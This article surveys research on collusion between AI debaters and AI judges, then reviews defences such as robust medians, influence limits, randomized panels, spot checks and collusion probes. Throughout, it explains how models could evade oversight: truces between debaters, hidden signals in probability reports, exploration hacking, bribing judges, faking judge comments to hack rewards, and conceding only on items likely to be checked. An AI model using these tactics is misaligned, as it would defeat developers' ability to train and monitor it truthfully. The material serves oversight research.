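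Some evidence suggests that debate favours honesty when debaters compete. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) measured how much better an agent scores when it argues for the right answer than when it argues for a wrong one. On 100 grade-school maths questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, this advantage was larger under debate than when the judge heard one argument, questioned a single agent or decided alone. Questioning a single agent was worse than deciding alone. But the researchers told each agent which side to argue, so the test couldn't show whether debaters would choose to go easy on each other.

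### Favours, later rounds and other goals

A debater might overlook an opponent's error in the hope that the opponent will return the favour in a later debate. Irving and colleagues argue that repeating debates doesn't change the best strategy. Suppose two equally strong debaters agree to ignore each other's errors, and each wins half the time. If one breaks the agreement, it wins the current debate. The worst the other can do in later debates is argue as well as it can, and the first debater would still win half of those, just as it would have under the agreement.

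However, the truce doesn't hurt the debaters on average, because each wins half the time with or without it. A small benefit from outside the game can therefore be enough to sustain it. If finding errors takes effort, both debaters are better off not looking, and the threat of a return to hard arguing discourages either from breaking the truce. Copies of one model could also keep the truce if they cared only about their combined score. The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) forbid debaters to concede, which rules out an open truce but doesn't stop a debater from arguing badly on purpose.

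A debater may also care more about getting a false answer approved than about winning, in which case it will stay silent about the error in the example. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can sometimes pursue another goal without giving up any wins. In the version of debate they studied, one debater reports a long series of probabilities and loses a dispute only if a report is wrong by more than a set margin. It can shift each report slightly within that margin to pass on information unrelated to the question. These shifts barely affect its chance of winning, but the information they carry can add up over many rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking several rounds together for persistent shifts, which limits this method of hiding information but doesn't rule out others.

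### Moves that training never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward a move only after a model has tried it. Suppose a critic exposes a type of error in one of every 100,000 responses, and training samples eight responses per debate. The winning move will then appear about once in 12,500 debates. If the critic never tries it, collusion can last no matter how much the critic would gain by exposing the error.

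Debaters could stop exposing each other's lies without intending to. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to point out lies because there are none left, and then lose to an opponent that starts lying again. A model could also deliberately avoid a behavior so that training doesn't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, address this problem for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The case makes four claims:

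- training has made the agent good at debate;
- an agent that is good at debate is mostly honest;
- continued training keeps it honest during use;
- the company can tolerate the errors that remain.

The first claim needs what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters couldn't gain much more reward by using strategies they haven't tried. A debater that hides its opponent's error gives up reward, so a guarantee would also be evidence against a truce. One of their six ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, its opponent probably had few easy ways left to gain reward. Another is to sample many arguments from a trusted model and measure the reward of the best one. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee.

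A reader commenting on the version that UK AISI posted online argues that a complete solution might be nearly as hard as aligning the model. For example, a model might know a password that would earn a reward, and trial and error would never find it unless the model chose to reveal it. The reader thinks developers can handle some cases at some levels of capability. Many errors in a debate should be easier to find than a password, though a critic could still keep quiet about the most subtle ones.

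### A judge that takes sides

The fixed total applies only to the debaters' scores. If a judge favors one debater and adds 0.2 to its score, the other loses 0.2 and the total is still 1. The losing debater has a strong incentive to object, but it can object only to that same judge.

Buhl and colleagues have to either assume in their safety case that this problem doesn't arise or solve it separately. Their judge is an AI model that simulates human judgement, and they need both the humans and the simulation to have limited systematic errors. Random errors matter less because they should average out during training. Their main worry about the simulation is that the judge might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent in training. They suggest testing whether the judge is capable of such deception, but leave open whether such a test would be convincing for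 a highly capable judge. They also hope that the measures against scheming debaters will work on judges.

Kovařík and Carey add that a debater might try to bribe or threaten the judge, and that this could work even if the debater couldn't follow through, as long as the judge believed it could. A judge whose weight depends on outcomes is a better target for a bribe than a frozen judge with nothing at stake, because it has something to gain and a debater may be able to deliver it.

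### Prover-estimator debate

Rivalry doesn't help if neither debater can find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test shows it isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim the number is prime, divide the possible values of the smaller factor into ranges, and claim that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know one of these claims is false, but the honest one can't say which.

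Their solution gives the debaters different jobs. The *prover* answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. The *estimator* gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The prover then picks one subclaim, labels the estimator's probability for it as too high, too low or about right, and splits that subclaim further. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim.

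The prover gains by correctly saying whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 90% chance of being true, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%. Before any scaling, the prover gains 0.3 on average by saying that 90% was too high, and loses 0.3 on average by saying that it was too low. The estimator's score is the negative of the prover's.

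If the dishonest prover divides the possible factors into ten ranges, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with the number not being prime. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so on average it earns nothing by challenging any of these probabilities.

The method works only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the subclaims can't easily change the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning that majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that all have to be right has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could make it fail every time.

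The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round so that lies in early rounds can't outweigh the truth in later ones. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the prover earns 1/64 if its initial answer matches a draw from the estimator's forecast. The rounds are then worth up to 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a prover with a correct, stable argument whose subclaims it can answer expects at least 1/64, whatever the estimator does. An estimator with somewhat more computing power can limit a dishonest prover to about 1/64 times its chance of being right. (A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.)

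In the equilibrium studied, the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can. The prover's answers are then right with a probability above 1 − 5ε, so ε is 1% for a 95% guarantee. In the three-round example, each debater must then come within about 0.00016 points of its best possible average score, although the score in a single debate can vary by more than a point. Suitable arguments must also exist for all but about 0.016% of questions.

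An estimator that goes easy on the prover isn't responding as well as it can, so this equilibrium rules out a truce between them, but the judge can still be biased. If an AI replaces the human judge and predictably favours the prover, the estimator does best by forecasting the biased verdicts, and the prover will give answers that the judge accepts, whether or not they are true. If the estimator can't predict the bias, a ten-point bias in the last round is worth up to 0.1 to the prover, more than six times the 1/64 it can expect for a correct answer.

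### An equilibrium that training did not reach

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as provers and estimators. The models debated answers to questions about long passages, and larger models judged the final claims. Neither role clearly improved. In the main run, the 1B estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's behaviour hardly changed, and its average reward remained mostly negative. In a sample debate with the 3B model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

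Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training may be unable to find an equilibrium with good incentives. This is a fair warning, but their experiment was a limited test of the method. The models were small, the debates were shallow and the judges' verdicts were noisy. The main run had at most 100 rounds of training, and the prover learned in only one of every five. They also trained the estimator directly on the judges' verdicts, so its reward was not simply the opposite of the prover's. Since the models never learned to play well, the experiment can't show whether skilled debaters would collude.

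### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had more success with a simpler game in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the model also played a critic that argued against the solution, and the judge voted eight times on each debate. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A third version rewarded correct answers directly.

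| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points).

Debate's larger benefit came after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic, which appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. Slower training may explain part of this, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions. But rivalry seems to matter too, since preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone.

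The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long attacks, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. They report that in concurrent work by Wells and others, accuracy rose but the critic fooled the judge with spurious criticisms.

The experiment is better evidence about reward hacking than about collusion, because it didn't measure whether critics held back criticism and the judge had no weight to gain. It does show that the reward for winning can overcome a tendency to agree. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions.

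Kenton and colleagues also ran a test that came closer to collusion. They weakened the judge, told the solver to give wrong answers and told the critic to steer the judge towards the wrong verdict, which meant defending wrong solutions. Peak accuracy was still about as high as in ordinary debate with the weakened judge, although the judge's verdicts were worse. The critic's instructions conflicted with its reward only when the solution was wrong, because the reward already encouraged it to attack correct solutions. They also consider such instructions a milder test than misaligned behaviour that a model has learned.

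In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that models that are already somewhat misaligned "could easily collude" to fool the judge. They plan to start with models that don't collude and train them in a way that keeps collusion from developing.

### Several judges with changing weights

Irving and colleagues suggested giving more weight to better judges, and identifying them by comparing them with the majority or testing them independently. They had human judges in mind, but a developer could do the same with AI judges. Each debater's score would then be the combined weight of the judges that voted for it. Giving more weight to a judge that favours the solver would help the solver exactly as much as it hurt the critic. Debate therefore gives the critic a reason to oppose the increase, but the critic also needs a way to prevent it.

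When judges' weights depend on verified results, the solver has an advantage over the critic. It can increase the weight of judges that tend to accept its answers by doing its best work whenever it recognises a check. The critic can't make a correct answer fail the check, but it can protect the record of a judge that favours it by conceding when the answer is correct and likely to be checked.

Suppose a judge with a weight of 0.2 gives a correct answer a 95% chance of being right, and a false criticism lowers this to 55%. If judges' forecasts count in proportion to their weights, the criticism earns the critic 0.08. But if the developer checks the answer, the judge's squared error is 0.2025 instead of 0.0025, so the judge loses weight. If the developer checks one answer in ten and the critic can recognise which ones, it will concede those and attack the rest. The critic then keeps 90% of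 its gains from false criticism, and the judge doesn't lose weight for accepting it. This requires a critic that plans beyond the current debate, which ordinary training doesn't directly reward.

Collusion doesn't require any planning when judges' weights are based on agreement. Suppose long criticisms sway three of five judges. In 40% of debates, a false criticism convinces those three that a correct answer is wrong. All five judges are right in the other 60%.

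| How the developer sets weights | Critic's score for a false criticism |
|---|---|
| Equally | 0.60 |
| In proportion to agreement with the majority | 0.71 |
| In proportion to verified accuracy | 0.47 |

Under agreement-based weights, every successful false criticism also increases the weight of the judges that believed it. The solver could likewise increase the weight of judges that are too easily impressed by its solutions, so the benefit goes to whichever side is better at persuading the majority. In a simple model of debate, Kovařík and Carey found that the debater who speaks second has an advantage, which here is the critic unless the developer lets the solver reply. If weights are based on verified accuracy instead, the two better judges in this example get most of the weight, so the correct verdict wins.

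A judge's preference for text like its own should matter less when both debaters are copies of one model, since they write in a similar style. When they are different models, the judge could favor the one whose writing is more like its own, and this could decide the debate.

A debater could also raise an allied judge's weight by telling it the truth. The small shifts that Holland and colleagues studied could carry a message that only the allied judge can read. If the solver used them to mark the answers it was sure of, its ally would forecast verified results better than the other judges and gain weight, and the critic would have no false statement to expose.

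## Limits on influence: caps, robust averages, blind assignment and ground-truth checks

A critic in a debate can attack a bad answer but can't reduce the weight of a judge that favours the solver. The developer can limit that judge's influence directly, and most methods for doing so come from older work on statistics, online ratings and peer review.

### Medians instead of averages

Suppose three honest judges give an answer 4, 5 and 5, and two colluders give it 10. The mean is 6.8, but the median (the middle score) is 5. The colluders can still exploit disagreement among the honest judges. If those three had given 3, 5 and 7, two scores of 10 would raise the median from 5 to 7. But two colluders can't push the median above the highest of the three honest scores.

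If a third colluder replaces one of the honest judges who gave a 5, the median rises to 10 and the mean to only 7.8. The median is therefore safer than the mean when colluders are a minority, but less safe when they are a majority.

When judges have unequal weights, a developer can use the weighted median, the score that splits the total weight in half. The weighted median fails once colluders hold half the weight, however few they are. The three allies among ten models gained 75% of the weight under eigenvector weighting, so they would control the median completely.

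Tian and colleagues compared these methods in their simulated network of five judges, three of which scored each answer. Without an attack, the median of all five judges' scores correlated with answer quality at 0.748, compared with 0.581 for the mean. The table shows how much the average reward for an answer changed when they made four of the five judges malicious.

| Attack | Mean | Median | Adaptive weights |
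|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional large shifts | −2.2% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Lowering every score | −52.1% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Raising every score | +39.3% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

The median did better than the mean against erratic judges and worse against judges that all pushed scores in one direction. When only one judge in the network was honest, at least two of the three judges on every answer were malicious, so they controlled the median. The honest judge's score still made up a third of the mean whenever it took part. The adaptive weights, which depend on closeness to the consensus, again gave results close to those of the plain mean.

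Judges often score several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and correctness. Taking the median of each quality separately can produce a combination of scores that no judge gave. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) instead uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' sets of scores. Like the ordinary median, it can withstand corruption of fewer than half the judges.

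The geometric median was tested on panels of three open-weight models, with some of the judges' scores replaced by false ones. In one test, with 30% of the scores replaced by random extremes, its error was about 19% lower than the mean's (1.18 against 1.45). With no false scores, its error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and typically about 1% higher. It had little advantage when the false scores were all zeros. The replacements were also random, so two of the three judges would have been corrupted together on only about a fifth of the items, whereas two colluding judges could coordinate on every item they targeted.

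*DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal consultation, uses the median score of three judges and doesn't let a judge grade models from its own company. When this rule removes a judge, the benchmark averages the other two scores. The rule avoids one source of bias, but averaging gives each remaining judge half the influence, so one judge that favors a model can move the result. With a spare judge from another company, the benchmark could still use the median and keep its protection.

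A developer can also cap the combined weight of each company's models. If three of five judges come from one company and together may hold at most 40% of the weight, they can't control the weighted median by themselves. But the developer has to know which model is behind each judge, and reading its output is a poor way to find out. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) tested evaluators on output from a smaller model that had been secretly substituted for the expected one. An evaluator based on Qwen3-8B accepted the substitute's output 92.9% of the time, and one based on GPT-5-nano accepted it 98.6%. A direct identity check rejected every substitution.

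### Influence earned from verified predictions

A fixed cap also limits the influence of the best judges. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a cap that rises as a rater proves useful. It is meant to limit manipulation, such as a seller creating fake accounts to praise its own products. Their algorithm, the influence limiter, records how much each rating changed the system's prediction for a user. When that user later rates the item, the algorithm checks whether the change made the prediction better or worse. With AI judges, a verified result could replace the user's rating.

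Each judge starts with a small budget. The budget grows when the judge reduces the error of the panel's forecast and shrinks when the judge increases it. The budget also limits how far the judge can move the forecast on each new item, so that even in the worst case the added error cannot exceed the budget.

For example, suppose the panel gives a program a 0.5 chance of passing, and a new judge with a budget of 0.02 believes the chance is 0.9. Moving the forecast to 0.9 would raise the squared error from 0.25 to 0.81 if the program failed. The limiter therefore lets the judge move it only to 0.52, which would raise the error to 0.27 after a failure. If the program passes, the judge has reduced the error by 0.019, and its budget almost doubles. After six such successes in a row, the judge can move the forecast to 0.9.

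If every judge starts with a budget of c/n, an attacker with up to n fake judges can add at most c to the total error over all items, no matter how few honest judges there are. With c = 1 and n = 50, each judge starts with 0.02, as in the example, and all 50 fakes together can add no more error than turning one perfect forecast into a completely wrong one. The fakes can't increase their combined budget by helping each other. If one pushes the forecast the wrong way so that another can correct it, the second gains only what the first lost.

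This protection also makes the system ignore much of what honest newcomers know. Budgets roughly double with each early success, so protecting against 5,000 fakes instead of 50 delays an honest judge by only about seven successes. The information lost from each honest judge grows with the logarithm of n/c. Resnick and Sami proved that no method with the same protection can avoid this growth, because an informed newcomer at first looks just like a lucky guesser. A system that had to withstand unlimited fakes would have to ignore everyone, so a developer who lets outsiders supply judges has to limit how many they can register.

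The guarantee has three important gaps:

- It counts only the immediate damage to a forecast, not the effect on later forecasts.
- It counts all items equally, so a judge could build up a budget on trivial items and spend it on an important one.
- It covers only verified items. If the developer checks a random tenth of them, the expected damage over all items could reach 10c. If the judge can tell which items the developer will check, there is no overall limit.

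*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a later protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do in a community whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The protocol protects every group of honest users at once, even groups with incompatible tastes, so it could suit judges that disagree for good reasons.

Trust based on participants' ratings of one another is easier to exploit. Suzuki, Tyou and colleagues (2023) simulated EigenTrust, the algorithm behind the *EigenBench* weights, in an online marketplace with 100 traders. Ten attackers traded honestly at first, then began cheating and giving one another top ratings. Their trust scores rose sharply and then fell as complaints accumulated if they cheated every outsider, but rose and stayed high if they delivered good products half the time. The scores also stayed high when half the attackers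 always sold good products but rated outsiders unfairly. An AI model that writes good answers but grades its rivals unfairly would resemble those attackers.

### Who judges whom

Academic conferences also have to deal with reviewers who arrange to review their friends' papers. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed assigning reviewers partly at random. Organisers set a maximum probability for each pairing of reviewer and paper, and an algorithm matches expertise as well as it can within those limits. On data from a 2018 machine learning conference, a limit of 50% still achieved 90.8% of the best possible match quality. According to *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), this method usually reduces match quality by 5% to 15%.

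Random assignment gives weaker protection when a policy submits thousands of answers. If three of ten judges are the policy's allies and the developer draws three judges at random for each answer, 18% of panels will include at least two allies, which is enough to control the median score. An author with one paper might not risk a deal on those odds, but a policy in training would be falsely rewarded on almost a fifth of its answers.

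Jecmen and colleagues also give an algorithm that efficiently prevents two reviewers from the same institution from receiving the same paper. The equivalent for AI judges is to allow only one judge per model family on each panel. If the three allies belong to one family, this reduces the 18% to zero. It doesn't help against allies from different families. Finding the best assignment is computationally intractable if the organisers can choose any set of pairs to keep apart.

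The draw should also not depend on the text of the answer. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* describes how authors can get the reviewer they want by adding background sentences that resemble that reviewer's own papers. A policy could likewise influence the text-based selection used by Li and colleagues. Their fixed weights were almost as accurate, so ignoring the text might reduce accuracy only slightly.

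Hiding who wrote an answer makes favouritism harder, but a judge may still recognise the writing style. Dietrich (2026), in *When Roles Fail*, found that GPT-5.2 used the phrase "not verifiable as stated" so regularly when assessing political statements that the phrase identified the model. Subtler clues can also reveal an author. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B was given only a paper's title and abstract and had to pick the author from five researchers with similar interests. It was right 42% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The human participants were right 11% of the time, so a person's inability to recognise an author is little evidence that an AI judge can't.

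Paraphrasing every answer would remove more of these clues, but it can also damage the answer. Paraphrasing also can't remove a signal carried by the content, such as an unusual example that two colluding models have agreed to use.

A developer can also forbid a model from judging any model that will later judge it. This prevents two models from trading favourable judgments directly, but not longer chains in which A favours B, B favours C and C favours A. To prevent those, the developer must keep policies and judges in separate pools, with no model moving from one to the other. That would also stop colluding models from raising a judge's weight by overrating its answers, as they could in Sparta Alignment. However, the developer would lose the advantage of using every model in both roles, and a judge that is disposed to help a policy would still favour it without getting anything in return.

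### How often to check

The most direct defence is to compare some verdicts with ground truth. A developer could combine these spot checks with peer prediction, scoring a judge against the correct answer on checked items and against the other judges on the rest. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) show in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that it can be better to drop the peer scores and give judges a fixed reward for unchecked items.

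Judges can coordinate on an easy signal instead of quality, as students grading each other's essays might do with length or spelling mistakes. Gao and colleagues proved that any method that only compares judges' reports, without information about how their impressions are distributed, will in some situations reward judges more for using the easy signal than for judging quality.

With plain spot checks, a judge's payment doesn't depend on the other judges' reports. The minimum checking rate is

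p = (gain from being dishonest) / (expected loss on a checked item).

In a hypothetical example, a judge earns 1 point for a correct verdict on a checked item. It is right 90% of the time if it reads the work carefully and 50% of the time if it reads only the title. Reading only the title therefore lowers its expected score on a checked item by 0.4 points. If that shortcut saves effort worth 0.05 points per item, the developer has to check at least 0.05/0.4 = 12.5% of items to remove the incentive to take it.

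Now suppose the judge also earns 1 point on unchecked items for agreeing with another judge. The judges always agree if they all go by the title, but only 82% of the time if they all read carefully. The developer therefore has to check more often for careful reading to earn the group more points than going by the title.

| Effort saved by not reading (points) | Checks needed with a fixed payment | Checks needed with peer scores |
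|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5% | 34% |
| 0.05 | 12.5% | 40% |
| 0.10 | 25% | 48% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 66% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 100% |

Even at the rates in the last column, it can remain an equilibrium for all judges to go by the title, because a judge that starts reading carefully will disagree with the others. The developer would have to check 61% of items to remove that equilibrium if effort is worth 0.05 points. Gao and colleagues examined peer-scoring methods and proved that those that work without such prior knowledge, including the robust Bayesian truth serum, never reduce the number of checks needed for this kind of guarantee. They had also used plain spot checks for peer grading in a large university class over three years, and report that the system worked well.

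The formula also applies to a judge that gains from approving the policy's answers. If the judge is 90% sure an answer is bad, approving it lowers the judge's expected score on a check by 0.8 points. If approval is worth 0.2 points to the judge, the developer has to check at least 25% of such answers. If it is worth more than 0.8, no checking rate is enough, and the developer has to make each check count for more points. This is difficult when the reward is judge weight, because a judge can't lose more weight than it has.

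Spot checks can reduce exaggeration in probability forecasts but not eliminate it. Under the quadratic rule, the expected penalty for overstating a forecast by x is only 2x². Suppose each percentage point added to the forecast is worth 0.001 points to the judge. The judge then does best to exaggerate by 25 percentage points if the developer checks 10% of items, by 12.5 if the developer checks 20%, and by 5 if the developer checks 50%.

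A developer with few known correct answers could also arrange judges in layers. Gao and colleagues describe a method by de Alfaro and others in which trusted graders check only the top layer, and peer prediction covers the layers below. This spreads a few checks over many judges, but it gives judges in neighbouring layers a chance to collude.

All these rates assume that neither the judge nor the policy can recognise a check in advance.

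### Biases that the whole panel shares

Without correct answers to check against, the developer can see that judges agree but can't tell whether they agree because an answer is good or because it is long and neatly formatted. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that in some cases no amount of data on judges' scores can settle this. In their model, each score depends on quality and on one irrelevant feature, such as length. If the two vary independently and to the same extent, swapping their roles would not change the pattern of scores.

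Researchers can test judges for a shared bias by deliberately changing features that shouldn't affect the score. They alter the formatting or length of some answers, or swap the order of two answers, while trying to keep the content the same. The same judges then score both versions. If a judge's score rises from 6 to 8 when an answer gains only headings, quality can't explain the difference. If several judges' scores rise together, they share the bias.

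VoirDire first uses these differences to reduce the components of the judges' scores that respond most to the rewrites. It then uses them to choose judge weights that make the combined score vary as much as possible between different answers and as little as possible between versions of the same answer.

Shin and Sala tested VoirDire on 12 datasets with panels of 11 or 20 small open-weight models. It beat all the other methods on 11 datasets, but the gains varied widely. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, the average error fell from 0.69 for the best alternative to 0.51. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot answers, it fell only from 0.98 to 0.95. On comments that might be toxic, VoirDire was slightly less accurate than an older method.

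The method can correct only for features that someone thinks to change. Shin and Sala had language models suggest features and used labelled examples to choose among them, so the method still needs some ground truth. A developer could have one model rewrite another's answers to measure how much a judge favours a familiar style. But a colluding judge that recognised the two versions could give both the same inflated score.

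VoirDire also doesn't penalise a judge for ignoring something important. Three judges that overlook the same bug will each give a program the same score before and after its formatting changes, so the method doesn't reduce their weight. To expose them, the developer would have to add a known bug and see whether their scores fell.

### Detecting collusion before the result is known

A developer might instead try to catch colluders by reading what they write or by examining the models' internal activity. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested such monitors on groups of three to eight AI agents. The agents discussed a case for four rounds, then voted for one of two options. In 1,000 of the discussions, some agents had secret instructions to push the group towards the option the evidence didn't support.

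AUROC measures a monitor's accuracy as the probability that it gives a randomly chosen case of collusion a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest case. A perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Two language models that read the discussions scored 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it. After the vote, the result reveals the colluders, and a simple rule that flags any vote for the wrong option scores 0.99. Before the vote, there is often no evidence to find, because in 57% of the attempts no colluder had argued publicly for the wrong option.

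Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, seemed to do much better. The best scored 0.99 before the vote and caught 86% of the attempts with a false alarm rate of 1%. Mohsin and Rahman also gave some agents the same secret instructions but had them refuse. The probe distinguished individual colluders from these refusers perfectly, with a score of 1.00, but the score fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instructions from the text the model was processing. The probe had mostly been detecting the instructions rather than the decision to follow them. In three repetitions with another task or other models, the score without the instructions was between 0.75 and 0.80.

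The researchers then trained a probe on agents that had all received the same instructions and could choose whether to collude. This probe scored 0.73 with the instructions removed, so the decision leaves some trace. With the instructions present, it caught 45% of collusion attempts at a false alarm rate of 1%. If one discussion in a thousand involved collusion, only about one alarm in 23 would be correct.

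Probes worked better, scoring 0.995, when the agents had learned the goal of colluding through training and had no secret instructions, although the probes may have been detecting some other trace of that training. This is encouraging for detecting AI judges that have learned to favour an ally, but the developer needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies rarely provide for closed models. Judges that grade separately also leave no discussion to read. If they favour the same policy only because they share its style, there may be no decision to collude for a probe to find.
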